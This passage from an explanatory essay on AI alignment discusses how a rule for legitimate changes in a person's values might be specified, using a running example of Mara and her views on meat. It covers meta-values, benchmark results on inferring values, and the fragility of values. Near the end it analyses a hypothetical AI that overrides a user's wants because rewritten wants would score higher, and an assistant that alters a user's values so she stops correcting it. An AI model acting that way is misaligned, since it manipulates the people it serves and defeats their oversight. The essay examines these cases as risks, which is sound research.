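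A developer must also choose when to assess the person and whether distant conflict counts for less.

These choices can reverse a verdict. Suppose Mara's attitude to meat runs from −1 to +1, she starts at 0, and either the arguments or the company's articles would take her to 0.6 in 20 weeks. The arguments cause 0.3 units of inner conflict a week and the articles cause 0.05. Total conflict may not exceed 5, and her distance from the baseline may not exceed 0.5. (Assume that the budget for total influence is large enough not to matter.)

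In the strict setting, the baseline is no intervention and every week of conflict counts equally. In the lenient setting, the baseline is a well-read friend who would have moved her to 0.5 anyway, and each week's conflict counts 10% less than the previous week's.

| Setting | Conflict from arguments | Conflict from articles | Distance from baseline in both cases | Verdict on these two constraints |
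|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Both forbidden |
| Lenient | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Both permitted |

Neither setting distinguishes the arguments from the company's influence. The constraint on factual error might do so if the developer counts Mara's beliefs about farms in general. If the developer counts only her beliefs about what the articles stated, the company passes, because every article was true. The result also depends on when Mara is assessed. If a newspaper exposes the company after 15 months, she will be content at 12 months but may be furious at 18.

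Some of these choices hardly lengthen the rule. Stating the four tolerances to two digits each takes about 27 bits, which fits in four characters of text, though it is hard to know which numbers to pick. But a standard of evidence, or a method for inferring Mara's layers of preference from her behaviour, could be a very long program. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that each choice involves normative commitments, and that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. Their formulas are a useful outline of m, but the parts they leave open could make up most of its length.

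### Simplicity and conservatism

One AI researcher has described two meta-values that seem to need much less detail to specify. *Simplicity* favours replacing many separate values with a few broad ones that explain them. *Conservatism* favours keeping the values one already has. Utilitarians, for example, start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. They gain clear answers to questions on which their old intuitions conflicted, but they give up some of those intuitions.

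A rule for updating could trade the two off by choosing the new values V′ that minimise

K(V′) + λ × D(V, V′)

where V is the person's present values, D measures how far the new values depart from them, and λ is the weight on conservatism. Suppose Mara, before she changed her mind, objects to hurting dogs, cats and horses but makes exceptions for pigs and cows. Describing this takes 100 bits. A single principle against hurting any animal that can suffer takes 60, and it departs from her present values by 30. If λ is 1, the principle scores 60 + 30 = 90, which beats the 100 she would score by not changing. If λ is 2, it scores 120, and she keeps her exceptions. The formula is short, but one number in it decides whether she gives up bacon.

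The researcher thinks it would be a mistake either to fully systematise values or to fully preserve them, and that finding the right balance would require a theory of morality and thinking that nobody has yet. Some readers doubted that simplicity deserves so much weight. One thought that utilitarianism went much too far towards it. Another compared moral judgement to chess, in which beginners learn a few rules and experts learn more and more exceptions. On that view, growing wiser could make a person's values longer to describe. People also feel little need to simplify some preferences, such as their tastes in food.

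Like the cap on influence, the formula doesn't account for how a change came about, so it can't distinguish a change caused by argument from one caused by flattery. It might help an AI notice when someone's values are likely to change, but it can't identify which changes are genuine.

### Whether meta-values should have the last word

Any rule that consults people's meta-values gives those meta-values authority over their other values. The philosopher who worried about circular and indeterminate idealisation also doubts that meta-values deserve this authority. Suppose a man wants a colleague to suffer and also wants not to have that desire. Most proposals let the second desire override the first, but it isn't obvious why a desire should take priority because it is about another desire. The same doubt applies to consistency, since someone may value being consistent but not enough to give up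 everything that conflicts with it.

Giving present meta-values final authority also makes them impossible to correct. Suppose Mara has always said that only arguments should change her moral views, and then the summer on the farm turns her against meat. By her own rule, she should discard the new conviction, but she might reasonably decide that the rule was too narrow because it left no room for learning from experience. A person can reject a method for revising her values because of what it would make her give up.

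Still, if Mara states a meta-value, such as not wanting advertising to decide what she eats, her statement is directly relevant to the question her assistant faces, unlike her liking for bacon. That seems a good reason for the assistant to give the statement special weight when it judges an advertisement, but a much weaker reason to let one general statement overrule everything else she cares about.

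This matters for the length of m. If meta-values always overrode other values, an AI could learn a few of them and apply them to everything else. If a cherished value can also count against a meta-value, the AI has to consult Mara's other values to decide which rule to use. Its program might still be a short instruction such as "adjust the rules and the values until they fit together". But there are many ways to make them fit, and somebody has to choose how much weight to give the rules and how much to give the values.

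### Learning the rule from examples

Developers may not need to write m, since they could give a model many examples of good judgement and let it learn the pattern. Arbital describes two problems with this. The AI would again depend on an unreliable signal from people. And unless the learned rule had a compact form that people could read, its good behaviour during development would be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

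A developer can now give a language model a rule in ordinary English, such as "follow changes that Mara would endorse if nobody had manipulated her", and the model can usually apply it to an example. The rule can be this short because the model has already learned a lot about what people mean by words like "manipulated". The complexity has moved from the rule into the model, and the rule works as intended only if the model has learned the right meaning.

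*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer the value behind someone's choices. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user had made between two AI agents. The agents the user chose always combined the same value with the same superficial feature. For example, the user always chose a formal agent that avoids harm over an informal agent that is just. The test question swapped the styles, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose the informal agent that avoids harm or the formal agent that is just.

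Only 30% of about 105,000 answers from nine models followed the value, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to reason step by step | Told to follow the deeper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
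| Average of all nine | 30% | 25% | 33% |

More examples didn't help, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Models followed tradition 51% of the time, much more often than they followed most other values.

It isn't clear that 100% would be the right score. The examples fit "she cares about avoiding harm" and "she likes a formal style" equally well, and people sometimes choose for superficial reasons. As with planners and rewards, choosing between the explanations requires an assumption about what people usually care about. The instruction to follow the deeper value supplied that assumption, but it raised the average by only three points. The models did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which value was at stake, so the difficult part seems to be inferring the value from the choices.

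The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The study tested what models inferred from examples in a prompt, and training them for the task might give better results. It shows that a model can discuss values fluently and still attend to the wrong feature, but it doesn't show how often current models do this.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, and tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted. Similarity between the values' descriptions hardly predicted the effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The best method based on comparing the models' internal activity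 when they applied the values reached 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 or so.

Liu and colleagues tested fairly small models, and they studied the values a model acts on, not its ability to recognise a user's. Still, their result is a warning for anyone who hopes to train an AI on a one-line rule for updating, because even a well-worded rule may reveal little about what else the training will change. They cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. But a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero, so developers may be able to predict some side effects before training. That would partly answer Arbital's worry about rules that nobody can read.

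### Long, hard to learn or fragile

People who call human values complex may mean that they take long to state, that they are hard to learn, or that a slightly wrong version would be disastrous. Something can have one of these properties without the others. A rule for recognising cats in photographs is too long for anyone to write by hand, but computers learn it from examples, and a small error in it only causes a few cats to be misidentified.

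A reward function and its opposite differ only by a minus sign, but an AI can't learn which one is right from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, and choosing the wrong one would be as bad as possible. So even a very short rule for updating could be hard to learn and dangerous to get wrong.

Arbital illustrates the fragility of value with a hypothetical definition of worthwhile happiness that takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing 50 specified that somebody must be conscious to enjoy the happiness. Much depends on which bytes are missing and how much power the AI has. An assistant that buys groceries can do far less damage with a flawed definition than an AI that redesigns the world.

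A small error can also matter more when an AI can change people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that is nearly certain what someone wants but allows a small chance that, if it overrides her, her new wants will be her real ones. Suppose it gives this a 1% probability. Leaving her alone is worth 10. Overriding her is worth 8 by the wants she probably has, but 500 if the unlikely theory is true, because the AI can give her wants that are very easy to satisfy. Its expected score for overriding her is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.92, so it overrides her.

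Arbital's remedy for fragile values is to build AIs that accept correction. This works well for most mistakes Mara's assistant could make. If it orders the wrong lentils, she complains, and it orders different ones next week. But if it mistakenly counts flattery as a good reason for her values to change, it may change them so that she no longer objects, and then she won't correct it.
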